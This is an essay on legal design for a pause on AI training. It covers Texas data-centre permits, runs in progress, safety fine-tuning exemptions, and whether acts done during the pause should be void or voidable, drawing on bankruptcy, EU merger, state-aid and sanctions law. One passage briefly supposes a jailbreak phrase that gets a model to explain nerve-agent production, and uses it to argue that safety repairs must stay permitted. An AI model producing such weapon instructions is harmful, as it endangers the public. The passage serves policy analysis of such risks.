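Local governments have also adopted restrictions. The board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted in September to pause new applications, according to a headline on DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* (2026). *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) cites a count of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres in November, of which about 33 were restrictive and passed.

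### Permits that officials issue by mistake

On 13 October, three weeks into the Texas permit pause, TCEQ's system approved stormwater coverage for a data centre near San Antonio. A campaigner had warned the agency about such approvals at a public meeting six days earlier, according to Texas Public Radio's *Despite Abbott moratorium, Texas kept on issuing data center permits* (2026). TCEQ later suspended at least 17 approvals. Texas Public Radio's *TCEQ suspends stormwater approvals, other data center-related reviews appear unchanged* (2026) reports that Sam Law, the FracTracker researcher, estimated that the suspended approvals had allowed clearing and excavation on 5.2 square miles. Law thought work might have continued after the suspension and asked for an inspection.

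A builder that had cleared 400 acres by then would want to argue that it had relied on the approval. Courts are usually unsympathetic to that argument when the permit was unlawful from the start. In *Parkview Associates v. City of New York* (1988), a developer was building a 31-storey tower in Manhattan under a permit that officials had issued by mistake. Zoning rules required a lower building. New York's highest court let the city revoke the permit for the excess height, and the developer eventually had to take down the top 12 floors.

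The Texas builders might have a better case if their applications met TCEQ's ordinary rules and conflicted only with the governor's letter, because a judge would first have to decide whether the letter could make the approvals unlawful. A pause law can prevent this argument by stating that no approval issued during the pause authorises forbidden work, whatever an official says or a computer system displays to the applicant.

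The developer in the invented example would struggle to use the vested-rights test because the United States does not require a permit to train a model, so the developer has no permit to rely on. Its lawyers could turn to another rule of zoning law, which often lets a lawful existing use continue after the rules change. For example, a corner shop can usually stay open when the city rezones its street for housing, although it might not be allowed to expand. But each further day of training makes the model more capable, so a judge could reasonably treat continued training as an expansion. Congress could also override these doctrines with clear statutory language, subject to the constitutional limits on taking property.

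### What to do with a run in progress

In the example, the developer needs 40 days of computing, at about 2 × 10²⁴ operations a day, to finish the last 40% of its run. Without a pause, it would finish on 10 April.

The legislature could make the developer stop at once. If the developer saves a checkpoint every six hours, it would lose at most 5 × 10²³ operations, a quarter of 1% of the run, and roughly $800,000 in rent. It would lose far more in rent on idle machines over the following 180 days. Stopping also leaves the developer with a partial model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, twelve times the threshold in the House bill. That model may already be capable, and someone could steal it.

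Letting the developer stop at the next checkpoint would save those last few hours of work. But the developer decides when to save checkpoints, so without a legal time limit it could schedule the next one for 10 April and finish the run. A 24-hour limit would prevent this while allowing at most 1% more training.

The law could also let the developer finish training under supervision. Its machines would not sit idle, but the model that the pause was meant to delay would still be completed. The state would also need competent inspectors on the first day of the pause, when the new department in Sanders and Casar's bill might have few people to send. Supervisors would need a fixed stopping point, because a developer can always train for longer. The law could hold the developer to a plan it had registered before the pause, in this case 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

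An exemption for existing runs would be the easiest option for developers and would need the fewest inspectors. The developer would finish on 10 April and could not start another large run for the remaining 140 days, which it might have spent preparing one anyway. A legislature could limit the exemption to runs at least half complete, but the percentage depends on a total that the developer chooses. A rival that had done 0.9 × 10²⁶ of a planned 2 × 10²⁶ operations would be 45% complete and could qualify by cutting the plan to 1.8 × 10²⁶.

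For a pause of 180 days, stopping within a fixed number of hours seems best. It destroys almost no work, and inspectors would mainly have to check whether the chips were still training. The case for supervised completion is stronger if the pause has no end date, because the developer may lose its rented machines and the engineers who understand the run.

### The rush to start early

Any exemption for existing work gives people a reason to start work before the pause begins. Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael found an example of this kind of behavior in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (2003). American law restricts logging where endangered red-cockaded woodpeckers live. In North Carolina, owners whose forests were closer to the birds were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them younger, apparently to keep woodpeckers from moving in.

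Texas developers now have a similar incentive, because Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November, takes office in January and has promised an immediate moratorium. TCEQ was issuing permits again by 16 November, although nobody had publicly lifted the grid pause by 28 November, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that SpaceX has received an air pollution permit for a planned $24 billion data centre. SpaceX may have applied long before the election, so its permit is weak evidence of a rush, but any company with an application ready has about two months to get it approved.

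Starting a project can take very little work. In England, planning permission normally lapses after three years unless the developer has begun work, and digging a trench for part of the foundations is enough. An AI developer could similarly start several large training runs by completing the first 1% of each and saving the checkpoints.

A legislature can discourage this by exempting only runs that began before it published the bill. At a steady pace, the run in the example would have begun around 31 December 2026. If legislators had published the pause bill on 1 December, the developer would have had notice of it before starting and would get no exemption. Denying the exemption would not punish the developer for starting the run, which was lawful at the time. But most bills fail, so a cautious developer might delay a run for months because of a bill that never passes.

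### Safety work that a ban on modification would stop

The House bill's reported ban on modifying or fine-tuning covered systems could also stop repairs. Suppose a user discovers a phrase that makes the older model explain how to produce a nerve agent. The ban would forbid the developer from fine-tuning the model to refuse. Adding a separate filter would be lawful only if "system" did not include the filter. If "system" covered the software that runs the model, the ban might also stop engineers from fixing a security flaw that could let hackers steal the weights. The U.S. Senate text of S. 4214 has a similar problem with buildings. It forbids "upgrading" a data centre but does not define the word, so better locks or a new fire-suppression system might count.

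A ban on fine-tuning would also stop some evaluations. Testers sometimes fine-tune a copy of a model to find out whether it has a dangerous ability that it does not show in ordinary use. The ban would prevent this even if they deleted the copy the same day.

An exemption for "safety work" would be too loose, because training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful. A drafter could instead permit security patches, evaluations, and fine-tuning that removes a specified danger, with a cap on the computing used for the fine-tuning. A cap of 10²³ operations per model would be 0.05% of the full run in the example. Developers would have to notify the authority of each change and run the same capability tests before and after it. Such tests can miss an improvement, but the cap limits how much a dishonest developer could gain. For urgent repairs, notice within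 a day or two would be enough, because waiting for permission would leave a known vulnerability open.

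## Choosing between void and voidable

A pause law could make a licence signed in breach of it void or only voidable. American judges have disagreed for decades about which rule should apply when a creditor breaches the bankruptcy stay, the halt to debt collection at issue in *City of Chicago v. Fulton*. Their cases show who has to act under each rule and what happens if nobody does.

### How the bankruptcy stay works

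The stay takes effect on filing, without a judge's order. The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *11 U.S.C. § 362 (Automatic stay)*, applies the stay to "all entities". They may not start or continue lawsuits over claims that arose before the filing, enforce earlier judgments, put liens on the debtor's property, or do anything else to collect an older debt. If a homeowner files on a Wednesday, the bank cannot auction the house on Thursday, even if it doesn't know about the filing.

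Public agencies are exempt from the automatic stay for some of their work. Friedland explains in *An Overview of the Automatic Stay* that an agency can go on protecting public health and safety but has to wait like any other creditor to collect a debt. For example, a state inspector can order a bankrupt factory to stop leaking solvent, but the tax office cannot seize the factory's bank account. Friedland adds that no clear rule separates the two roles.

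A creditor that wants to act despite the stay has to ask the bankruptcy court for relief, and it needs a good reason, such as a debtor who has let the insurance on a mortgaged house lapse. The judge can terminate the stay, which frees the creditor from that day on, change its terms, or annul it, which lifts it retroactively. Suppose a bank sells a house on 3 May, in breach of the stay. If the judge annuls the stay, the sale stands, but if the judge only terminates it on 1 June, the sale is still a breach and the bank will probably have to hold another.

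A person harmed by a creditor's wilful breach of the stay can recover the loss, including lawyers' fees, and sometimes punitive damages. Courts generally call a breach wilful if the creditor knew about the bankruptcy and meant to do the act, even if it honestly thought the act was lawful. A creditor facing such a claim can ask the court to annul the stay. In *In re Ikechukwu H. Okorie* (2024), a doctor claimed in the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Mississippi that PriorityOne Bank had breached the stay. The court denied his motion and, in the same opinion, annulled the stay at the bank's request.

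### The farm in Walworth County

The statute does not say whether an act in breach is void or voidable. Courts that call such acts void usually start with a case about a Wisconsin farm. Ernest Kalb and his wife had mortgaged the farm, and their lenders began to foreclose in March 1933. The sheriff sold it in July 1935. On 6 September the bankruptcy court reinstated Kalb's petition under a Depression-era law that gave farmers more time to pay and stopped foreclosures in the meantime. Ten days later the county court confirmed the sale anyway. Nobody had asked either court for a stay, and the Kalbs did not appeal. The sheriff evicted the family the following March.

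People who don't appeal against a judgment are normally bound by it. The Kalbs instead started new lawsuits, one for the return of the farm and another for damages from the lenders, the sheriff and the county judge. Lawyers call this a collateral attack, because it challenges a judgment in a separate case. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed it in *Kalb v. Feuerstein* (1940). Congress had taken away the county court's power over the farm, so the confirmation of the sale was "not merely erroneous but was beyond its power, void". It did not matter whether the Kalbs had raised the point in the county court, or could have.

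The justices relied heavily on the purpose of the law. Congress had written it for farmers who could not afford to litigate, and had provided local commissioners, some without legal training, to help with the paperwork. Requiring those farmers to fight in a second court would have defeated that purpose. The U.S. Supreme Court left it to Wisconsin law whether the judge and the sheriff owed damages, so two officials who had carried out what looked like a routine foreclosure still faced a lawsuit.

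### A tax penalty that nobody contested

Russell and Linda Schwartz and their construction company filed for bankruptcy in February 1983. In October 1984 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), apparently unaware of the case, assessed a tax penalty of $65,819.25 against Russell. The couple did not contest it before they left that bankruptcy in March 1985. They filed for bankruptcy again in 1987, and the IRS claimed $90,787.67. They then objected for the first time that the 1984 assessment had breached the stay in the earlier case.

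The Schwartzes owed the penalty if the assessment was voidable, because it was too late to object, but if it was void, there had never been a penalty. In *In re Schwartz* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that it was void. The court reasoned that a debtor who had to find and challenge every breach of the stay would spend time and money on that instead of on recovering financially. The judges also worried that if an act in breach were valid until someone objected, creditors might break the stay on purpose, since they could keep the profit if nobody noticed for long enough.

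Other appeals courts follow the same rule. In *In re Napoleon G. Soares* (1997), a man was trying to save his home from a credit union. The First Circuit held that the steps the credit union had taken against him during the stay were void, and it refused to validate them. The Second Circuit, in *Eastern Refractories v. Forty Eight Insulations* (1998), also regards acts in breach of a stay as void from the start, though it accepts that annulling the stay can validate them. The rule is easy to teach. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department covers it for deputies in a manual entry of a few lines, *Violation of Automatic Stay*.

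### An injured man who sued too soon

The case for voidability comes mostly from people who broke the stay by accident. Robert Sikes was injured on a drilling vessel in April 1983 and had three years to sue. He and his wife sued in March 1986, about five weeks before the deadline, without knowing that the owner, Global Marine, had gone into bankruptcy that January. When they found out, they promptly asked the bankruptcy court for permission to continue. The court gave permission in 1987, in orders that covered dozens of injury claims. By then the three years were up, and Global argued that the original lawsuit had been void and that any new one would be too late.

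In *Sikes v. Global Marine, Inc* (1989), the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, let the couple continue. It relied mainly on the word "annulling" in the statute, which gave judges a power to validate acts done in breach of the stay. Strictly speaking, nothing can cure a void act, so the court reasoned that these acts must be voidable. It also cited section 549 of the bankruptcy statute, which says a trustee "may avoid" certain transfers made after the filing. That wording would be odd if the transfers were already void. The justices in *Kalb* could not have drawn the same conclusion, because bankruptcy courts in 1940 had no express power to annul a stay.

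One judge dissented. He agreed that a bankruptcy court could validate a lawsuit, but he thought this court hadn't done so, since its orders did not mention the earlier filing. His objection is fair, because the majority read retroactive validation into an order that said only that claims could "commence" and "proceed".

The Ninth Circuit answered the argument about annulment in *Schwartz* by holding that when a judge annuls a stay, there has been no violation, so the question of whether violations are void does not arise. In *Easley v. Pettibone Michigan Corporation* (1993), the Sixth Circuit called this "a needless legal fiction", because the act did take place while the stay was in force. The Sixth Circuit seems right about the logic, but that doesn't make voidability the better policy. A legislature can make acts void and also let a court save some of them, if it accepts a slightly loose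 use of the word "void".

In the Third Circuit's *In re Leonard J. Siciliano* (1994), a sheriff held a foreclosure sale three days after the homeowner filed for bankruptcy. A later Third Circuit opinion recounts that nobody had told the sheriff about the filing. The bankruptcy court dismissed the lender's request for relief because it considered the sale void. According to vLex's *Siciliano, In re*, the appeals court held that this was an error because the bankruptcy court had the authority to validate the sale.

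The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Violations of the Automatic Stay Void or Voidable* lists the First, Second, Ninth and Tenth Circuits as treating acts that breach the stay as void, and the Third, Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh as treating them as voidable. Such counts are rough, since the Eleventh Circuit has more recently described these acts as typically "void and without effect" and then validated one.

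### Who has to go to court

Both groups of courts accept that a judge can annul the stay. Under either rule, then, a creditor can often save its act if it has a good excuse but usually loses if its excuse is bad. The Third Circuit asks whether the creditor knew of the bankruptcy, whether the debtor behaved dishonestly or unreasonably, and whether the creditor would suffer if the act failed. The First Circuit is stricter and validates acts only in unusual cases.

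Carl Easley's case shows that treating an act as voidable rather than void may do little to protect it. He said that a forklift made by a Pettibone company had injured him in July 1985, and he sued in July 1988, five days before the deadline. Pettibone had been in bankruptcy for more than two years and immediately told him that the bankruptcy stay forbade his lawsuit. The stay ended that December, and a special rule gave him 30 days to file again, but he did not. In 1990 a bankruptcy judge annulled the stay to save his lawsuit. The Seventh Circuit reversed that decision in 1991 because the bankruptcy court no longer had jurisdiction to annul the stay. Two years later, the Sixth Circuit held that the lawsuit was voidable and then voided it. Under its rule, judges set aside an act that breaches the stay unless the debtor has unreasonably hidden the stay or is using it unfairly, and Pettibone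 had done neither.

The choice between void and voidable matters most when nobody goes to court. Under the void rule, a creditor that wants its act to stand has to ask for annulment, and a debtor who stays silent loses nothing. Under the voidable rule, the act stands until the debtor or the trustee has it set aside. The Schwartzes said nothing for years, and they won only because the penalty was void. The Sixth Circuit thought that *Schwartz* exaggerated the difference, because a debtor who is sued has to respond either way, if only to tell the court about the stay. That is true of lawsuits, but a tax assessment, a licence or a transfer of shares can stand for years without anyone having to respond to it.

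In the Fifth Circuit, an act in breach of a bankruptcy stay can survive without a formal annulment of the stay. The American Bankruptcy Institute reports that the circuit's decision in *McConathy* (2024) upheld a bankruptcy court that had let a lawsuit in Kansas go ahead without formally annulling the stay. This approach means parties need not apply for an annulment, but it makes it harder to tell from the court's orders which acts are valid.

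Debtors can abuse the void rule too. Rajesh Patel filed for bankruptcy in 2016, then took part in an arbitration against his brother's family, where he made an opening statement and pursued his own claims. He and his lawyer knew that the bankruptcy stay applied, but kept quiet about it as a "poison pill" in case they lost. When they lost, Patel argued that the award was void. The bankruptcy court annulled the stay, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld the annulment in July 2025 in *In re Rajesh C. Patel* (available on FindLaw).

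### Can a court change the past?

Patel's main argument on appeal came from *Roman Catholic Archdiocese of San Juan v. Acevedo Feliciano* (2020), a dispute over Catholic school pensions in Puerto Rico. A local court had issued orders in March 2018, when the case was in federal court and the local court had no jurisdiction over it. The federal court sent the case back in August and backdated its order to March, which would have made the local orders valid. The US Supreme Court held that the federal court could not do this. A court may correct its records to show what really happened, but it may not backdate an order to give another court jurisdiction that it lacked.

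Debtors soon argued that *Acevedo* also barred courts from annulling a bankruptcy stay. A bankruptcy court in New York agreed in *In re Telles* (2020). Later that year, an appellate panel in the Ninth Circuit disagreed in *In re Merriman*, and almost every court since has agreed with the panel. It held that *Acevedo* did not concern a bankruptcy court's power over the stay, which comes from the statute. Annulment also removes an obstacle to enforcing a decision by another court or an arbitrator, rather than creating jurisdiction.

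The Eleventh Circuit adopted this reasoning in *Patel* and added that Patel's argument went too far. If the bankruptcy court's exclusive control over a debtor's property kept the court from lifting the stay retroactively, it would also keep the court from lifting the stay for the future.

Under *Acevedo*, courts have no general power to backdate their orders to cure a breach. A pause law meant to allow such cures must therefore expressly give someone that power and keep it in force after the pause ends. Otherwise, there may be nobody left who can help people in Easley's position.

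### How long a void judgment stays open to attack

People may lose the chance to challenge an act by waiting too long, even if the act never had any effect. The U.S. Supreme Court held this for one common way of attacking federal judgments in *Coney Island Auto Parts Unlimited, Inc. v. Burton* (2026). A bankrupt car parts supplier claimed that Coney Island owed it about $50,000. It sent the court papers by post, allegedly to the wrong recipient or in the wrong form, and won a default judgment in 2015. The supplier's trustee wrote to Coney Island's chief executive about the judgment in April 2016, but Coney Island asked the court to set it aside only after a marshal took money from its bank account in 2021.

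Federal procedure requires such a request "within a reasonable time". Coney Island argued that no limit could apply because time cannot make a void judgment valid. Justice Samuel Alito replied that time does not cure most other legal errors either, yet courts still set deadlines for challenging them. A reasonable time might last until someone tried to collect, if the defendant had never heard of the case. Coney Island had known about the case for about five years, and it did not argue that it had acted within a reasonable time.

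The decision overturned the practice of most federal appeals courts. Blansky (2026), in *Challenging Void Judgments After Coney Island*, writes that many lawyers had treated "void" as a way around time limits. But the justices did not decide what time limits apply to other routes, such as a separate lawsuit like the Kalbs'. The deadline also comes from a rule about motions against judgments, so it would not apply to a licence, which involves no judgment. If a pause law made licences void and set no time limit, the parties could argue about them for decades.

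### Similar words and opposite results in England

English courts have reached different conclusions about lawsuits started without the required permission. Police in South Wales detained a man named Seal under mental health legislation in 1997, and he sued shortly before the six-year deadline. The *Mental Health Act 1983* allows such a claim only with the High Court's permission, which he had not sought. In *Seal v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2007), the House of Lords held by three to two that his lawsuit was a nullity. He could not start another because the deadline had passed.

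The court reached the opposite result in *Re Saunders* (1997), where a creditor had sued a bankrupt without the permission that the *Insolvency Act 1986* requires. Mr Justice Lindsay held that a court could grant permission afterwards, and judges in insolvency cases have continued to take that view since *Seal*.

Both statutes, in similar terms, bar anyone from bringing the proceedings without permission. Lord Bingham explained in *Seal* that proceedings brought without it are invalid if Parliament meant to give the defendant substantial protection, but that the court can forgive the mistake if Parliament only meant to regulate procedure. This test is sensible but hard to apply in advance, as the three-to-two vote suggests. A pause law worded only as "no person shall grant a licence" would leave a judge to apply the same test, perhaps years after the customer has paid.

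### India's stricter moratorium

India's *Insolvency and Bankruptcy Code* (2016) imposes a moratorium when a tribunal accepts a company's insolvency case. In *Alchemist Asset Reconstruction v. Hotel Gaudavan* (2017), someone started an arbitration against the hotel company after the moratorium began in March 2017. When a court in Rajasthan agreed to hear an appeal arising from the arbitration, the Supreme Court of India stopped the appeal. The judges held that the arbitration was "non est in law", meaning that it did not legally exist. They also quashed a criminal complaint against the professional running the insolvency.

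The Indian code does not give the tribunal an express power to annul the moratorium, so a creditor who unknowingly breaks it has much less chance of having the act validated than one in Texas. The act fails whether or not anybody knew about the moratorium. Punishment is limited to people who knowingly and wilfully allow a creditor to break the moratorium, and they can go to prison for up to five years.

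### Winding-up orders that Parliament made void afterwards

In April 2020 the British government announced that it would restrict winding-up petitions, in which creditors ask a court to close a company down. It wanted to protect companies that the pandemic had left unable to pay their debts. Parliament did not pass the *Corporate Insolvency and Governance Act 2020* until late June, and in the meantime courts kept making winding-up orders under the existing law.

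Under Schedule 10 of the Act, if the new restrictions would have prevented an order made from 27 April onwards, the court "is to be regarded as having had no power to make" it, and the order is void. A liquidator might already have dismissed the staff and begun to sell the stock, so the Act lets the court give directions to restore the company to its position before the creditor's petition. It also protects the official receiver and other liquidators from civil and criminal liability for what they did under the order.

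The protection addresses the problem that *Kalb* left to Wisconsin. A liquidator who follows a court order cannot know that Parliament will cancel it two months later. The directions are at least as useful, because someone has to decide in each case what to do about dismissed staff and stock that customers have taken. The Act gives no similar immunity to the creditor who brought the petition.

### What this means for an AI pause

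The bankruptcy stay protects a particular debtor, who usually has good reason to object to a breach, whereas a pause on AI would protect the public. In the invented example, the developer licenses its model on 1 June 2027 for $50 million, and both sides want the deal, so if the licence were voidable and only the parties could object, it would probably never come before a court. A pause that relies on voidability therefore has to let the authority object as well.

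Making every licence void would avoid that problem but would invite tactics like Patel's. A customer could run the model for 18 months and then claim it owed nothing. If prices rose, the developer could declare its own licence void and sell to someone else. Under the better rule, the authority could have a licence set aside, and so could a customer who did not know of the breach when it signed, but the developer could not.

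The weakness of this rule, which troubled the court in *Schwartz*, is that a licence nobody discovers will stand. A generous time limit for challenges would help. A bankruptcy trustee has two years from a transfer to challenge it, or less if the case closes sooner. If a pause law copied this and treated the end of the pause as the close of the case, the authority would have only 88 days to find the licence in the example. A better limit would be two years from when the authority learns of the breach, with a final cut-off six years after signature, which in the example would be 1 June 2033.

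Shares need the opposite treatment, so a pause law should leave them valid and punish the company and its managers. Suppose the developer raises $2 billion during the pause by issuing new shares to pay for forbidden training. Within weeks, the shares may have passed to pension funds and small investors who cannot tell them from older ones. Delaware's experience shows how disruptive void shares can be. In *STAAR Surgical v. Waggoner* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that shares were void because the company had not followed the proper steps in creating them. Delaware later passed a law that lets companies and courts repair such defects.

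Permits are the easiest acts to make void, because the state issues them and can publish a list of those it has cancelled. This would have helped in Texas, where a computer system approved stormwater coverage during the governor's pause. The builder would lose the permit but should not face a fine for work it did before anyone told it the permit was void.

A sale of weights is a harder case. American bankruptcy law protects some people who buy a house from a bankrupt owner without knowing of the bankruptcy. In *Burkart v. Coleman* (2008), the Ninth Circuit considered a couple who had sold their home without authority while bankrupt. The appellate panel below had found that the sale did not breach the stay and that the buyer could rely on this protection. Letting an innocent buyer keep a house does little harm to anyone but the creditors, whereas letting one keep the weights would put the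 forbidden model in a second company's hands. A sale of weights should therefore be void, and the seller should refund the buyer and compensate it for its losses.

| Legal act in breach of the pause | Effect | Who may object | Time limit | Protection for people who did not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to use a covered model | Voidable | The authority; a customer who did not know | Two years from learning of the breach, and at most six from signature | Refund, and no penalty for earlier use |
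| Sale of weights | Void | The authority or the buyer | None for ownership; six years for money claims | Refund and compensation, but no right to keep the weights |
| Permit for forbidden work | Void | The authority or anyone the work affects | None while the pause lasts | No penalty for work done before notice |
| Issue of shares | Valid | Nobody | Not applicable | Investors keep their shares |

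"Did not know" should refer to the facts, not the law. A bankruptcy filing can easily escape a creditor's notice, but a national pause on AI would be widely reported. A customer may still be unable to find out how many operations a developer used to train a model, or on which dates. Under the rule on house sales, the buyer loses its protection if someone has recorded the bankruptcy in the land registry before the buyer records the sale. Similarly, an AI authority could keep a public register of models that developers may not license or sell. A customer who checked the register, found nothing and had no other reason for suspicion would count as innocent.

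Other companies will carry out these deals without being parties to them. A cloud provider might copy weights to a buyer's account because a customer with a valid password asked it to. The provider is in much the same position as the sheriff in Wisconsin, and a pause law could give it the protection that the British Act gave liquidators. The protection should end when the authority notifies the provider, because the provider can refuse from then on.

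## Making validity depend on later approval

A pause law could make a licence's validity conditional instead of making the licence void or voidable. A licence signed during the pause would then be valid only if the authority later approved the model. European merger control, European state aid law and American sanctions all cover acts done before approval, but they give late approval very different effects.

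### Mergers that close too early

Companies planning a large merger in the European Union must notify the European Commission, and article 7 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004) bars them from implementing the merger until the Commission clears it. These rules usually apply if the companies' combined worldwide turnover is above €5 billion and at least two of them have EU turnover above €250 million each. The Commission has 25 working days for an initial review and another 90 if it has serious doubts. With extensions, the two stages can take 160 working days, or more than seven months.

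Suppose a brewer buys a rival for €3 billion and takes control on the day it signs. Article 7(4) makes the validity of the purchase "dependent on" the Commission's later decision. The purchase is valid if the Commission clears it. If the Commission prohibits it, it can order the brewer to sell the shares or assets and to restore the earlier situation as far as possible. Until the Commission decides, a bank that wants to lend against the rival's breweries cannot be sure who owns them.

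This uncertainty is limited because the merger counts as approved if the Commission misses its deadline. But the Commission's time starts only once it has a complete notification, so a brewer that never notifies it can leave the ownership in doubt for years.

The rule would disrupt trading on a stock exchange, where thousands of people may sell to a bidder without knowing whether it needs clearance. Trades in listed securities are therefore valid unless the buyer and seller knew, or ought to have known, that they were breaking the standstill. A bidder may also buy shares in a public bid before clearance if it notifies the Commission without delay and does not vote them, so it owns the shares without controlling the company. A pause law could similarly let a customer sign a contract for a model but forbid the developer to provide access.

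The Commission can exempt companies from the standstill, even after the transaction, if waiting would do serious harm. A failing bank, for instance, may need to be rescued in less than five weeks. Companies that deliberately or negligently close early without an exemption can be fined up to 10% of turnover (Official Journal of the European Union, 2004). The same maximum applies to failing to notify. Later clearance makes the merger valid but does not cancel either fine.

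### What Altice did before it had approval

According to Cuatrecasas' *The General Court of the European Union upholds the fine* (2021), the telecoms group Altice agreed on 9 December 2014 to buy PT Portugal. The price was about €7.4 billion. The European Commission cleared the purchase in April 2015, on condition that Altice sell its existing Portuguese businesses. Three years later the Commission fined Altice €124.5 million for acting on the purchase before it was cleared.

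Altice involved itself in PT Portugal's business before the purchase was cleared. Röhrig, Dankerl and Sielmann (2024) report that the Commission objected to the veto rights the purchase agreement gave Altice and to the exchange of sensitive information between the companies. Altice had also given instructions about a marketing campaign. A buyer may protect the value of what it is buying, for example by forbidding the seller to dispose of the main network before closing, but Altice's vetoes extended to ordinary business decisions. According to Cuatrecasas, the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, confirmed that merely being able to exercise decisive influence can breach the standstill.

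The Commission had fined Altice €62.25 million for failing to notify the purchase in time and another €62.25 million for implementing it early, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *European Court of Justice Confirms Altices Gun-Jumping Violation* (2023). Altice argued that this punished it twice for the same conduct, but the courts upheld both fines. The General Court did reduce the total by €6.22 million in 2021 because Altice had told the Commission about the purchase before signing and immediately afterwards, as Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* reports. In 2023 the European Court of Justice cut the fine for failing to notify by another €3.1 million, according to *Gun-Jumping in M&A* (Engel, Kuhn and Liu, 2023), which left Altice owing about €115 million.

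Altice kept PT Portugal and was fined about 1.6% of the purchase price for acting before the Commission cleared the purchase. The original fine was the largest for this kind of breach until 2023, when the Commission imposed €432 million on Illumina, a fine it later withdrew. Conditional validity played no visible part in Altice's punishment. Nobody had reason to dispute who owned the company once the Commission had cleared the purchase, so a buyer confident of clearance has only the fine as a reason to wait.

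A developer might try to avoid a standstill by dividing its work into steps that look harmless separately. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* explains that, under merger law, companies need clearance before the first step of a transaction if its steps depend on each other. A pause law could likewise treat several training runs as one if each starts from the weights the previous one produced.

### Subsidies that governments pay too early

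State aid is a subsidy, tax break or other advantage that a government gives to particular companies. Under Article 108(3) of the *Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, governments must tell the European Commission about aid they plan to give and may not give it until the Commission reaches a final decision. A competitor can enforce this standstill in a national court.

Unlike the merger regulation, the Treaty has no rule on how a later approval affects aid that a government has already paid, so the European Court of Justice had to supply one in *Fédération Nationale du Commerce Extérieur des Produits Alimentaires* (1991), usually called FNCE. In April 1985, while the Commission was still examining the arrangements, French ministers set the rates of a levy that helped pay for public bodies in the fishing industry. The Commission ended most of its examination that October. Two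 trade associations asked the French courts to annul the ministers' order, and the government could point out that the Commission no longer objected.

The European Court of Justice held that the later approval did not retroactively cure the breach. It reasoned that the Commission alone decides whether aid is compatible with the common market, while national courts protect the people harmed by early payment. If approval also validated the earlier measures, those people would lose their protection once it was given. The judges added that this would give a "favourable outcome" to a government that had ignored the standstill. A government that expected approval could then pay the aid before asking for it.

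FNCE did not settle what the recipient of the aid has to give back. That question came before the judges in a case about CELF, a French cooperative that combined small orders for books from booksellers abroad. The state subsidised CELF from 1980 to 2002 to cover the extra cost of handling these orders. In 1992 SIDE, a competitor, asked the Commission whether it knew about the aid, and learned that France had never notified it. The Commission approved the aid in 1993, but SIDE got the approval annulled. The Commission's second approval, issued in 1998, was also annulled, and it issued a third in 2004. Meanwhile, a French appeal court ordered the state to recover the money.

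In *Centre d'exportation du livre français (CELF)* (2008), the European Court of Justice held that EU law does not require full repayment of aid paid early if the Commission has since approved it. The standstill exists to ensure that companies never receive incompatible aid, so early payment has not defeated that purpose once the Commission finds the aid compatible.

Competitors have still suffered, because they faced subsidised competition sooner than they should have. The recipient has also gained something it was not entitled to, because it would otherwise have had to borrow the money and pay interest while it waited. A national court must therefore order the recipient to pay interest for the period when the aid was unlawful. Under national law, the court can also order repayment of the aid, which the government can then lawfully pay again. The court may also have to award compensation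 to competitors.

The judges recognised that the recipient had also gained a stronger position in the market while the breach lasted, an advantage that interest does not measure. A subsidised exporter may win customers who never return to its rival, and the rival will recover that loss only if it sues and proves the loss.

The approvals in CELF were also annulled. The judges held that interest runs between an approval and its annulment, unless there are exceptional circumstances, because a recipient cannot rely on an approval that is under challenge in court. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Court of Justice a twenty year duration of a State aid case* (2010) reports a later ruling that the case's extraordinary length was not an exceptional circumstance.

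### Void transfers and later licences under US sanctions

When the US government blocks a person's property under its sanctions laws, the owner keeps title, but nobody may deal with the property without a licence from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). If a sanctioned businessman with $10 million in a New York bank signs the account over to his cousin, the cousin gets nothing, because current regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations make the transfer "null and void" and say it cannot be the basis of any right. The *OFAC general note on the boilerplate provision* explains that every set of US blocking regulations contains such a rule, and it appears in OFAC's *Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations* (2022).

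OFAC can still validate the transfer by issuing a licence, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) allows "before, during, or after" the event. Like the annulment of a bankruptcy stay, the licence can apply retroactively. It removes only the defect that the sanctions caused, so if the cousin had forged the businessman's signature, the cousin would still get nothing. OFAC must also state in the licence that it covers earlier transactions. An ordinary licence applies only to future transactions, so obtaining one does not cure an earlier breach.

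The regulations separately protect whoever was holding the property, usually a bank. If the New York bank moved the money by mistake, it can ask OFAC not to treat the transfer as void against it. It must show that it did not break the rules wilfully, that it had no reasonable cause to know or suspect that the transfer needed a licence it lacked, and that it reported the full circumstances promptly after discovering the problem. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Effect of transfers violating the provisions of this part*, filing the report does not count as evidence that the bank was innocent, so prompt reporting alone does not protect a careless bank.

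The same regulation voids court process that affects blocked property without a licence. A supplier with a valid judgment against the businessman cannot seize the account, even though the supplier has done nothing wrong and no other creditor objects.

### How the three systems compare

| | EU mergers | EU state aid | US sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of later approval | The merger is valid, but the fine remains | It does not cure the earlier breach, and the recipient owes interest | A licence can validate the transfer from the start if OFAC says so in it |
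| Certainty | Good once the companies notify, because silence counts as approval | Poor, because competitors may litigate for years | The transfer plainly fails, but parties cannot predict whether or when OFAC will license it |
| Incentive to wait | Fines of up to 10% of turnover | Weak if approval is likely, because interest costs little | Strong, because the buyer gets nothing and a wilful breach is a crime |
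| Harm to innocent parties | Low for investors on an exchange, higher for staff if the Commission breaks up the company | The recipient pays, although the government broke the rule | High for a buyer, while a bank can protect itself |
| Burden on the regulator | Heavy, because it must examine every notified merger by a deadline | Shared with national courts and competitors | Mostly limited to cases in which somebody applies |

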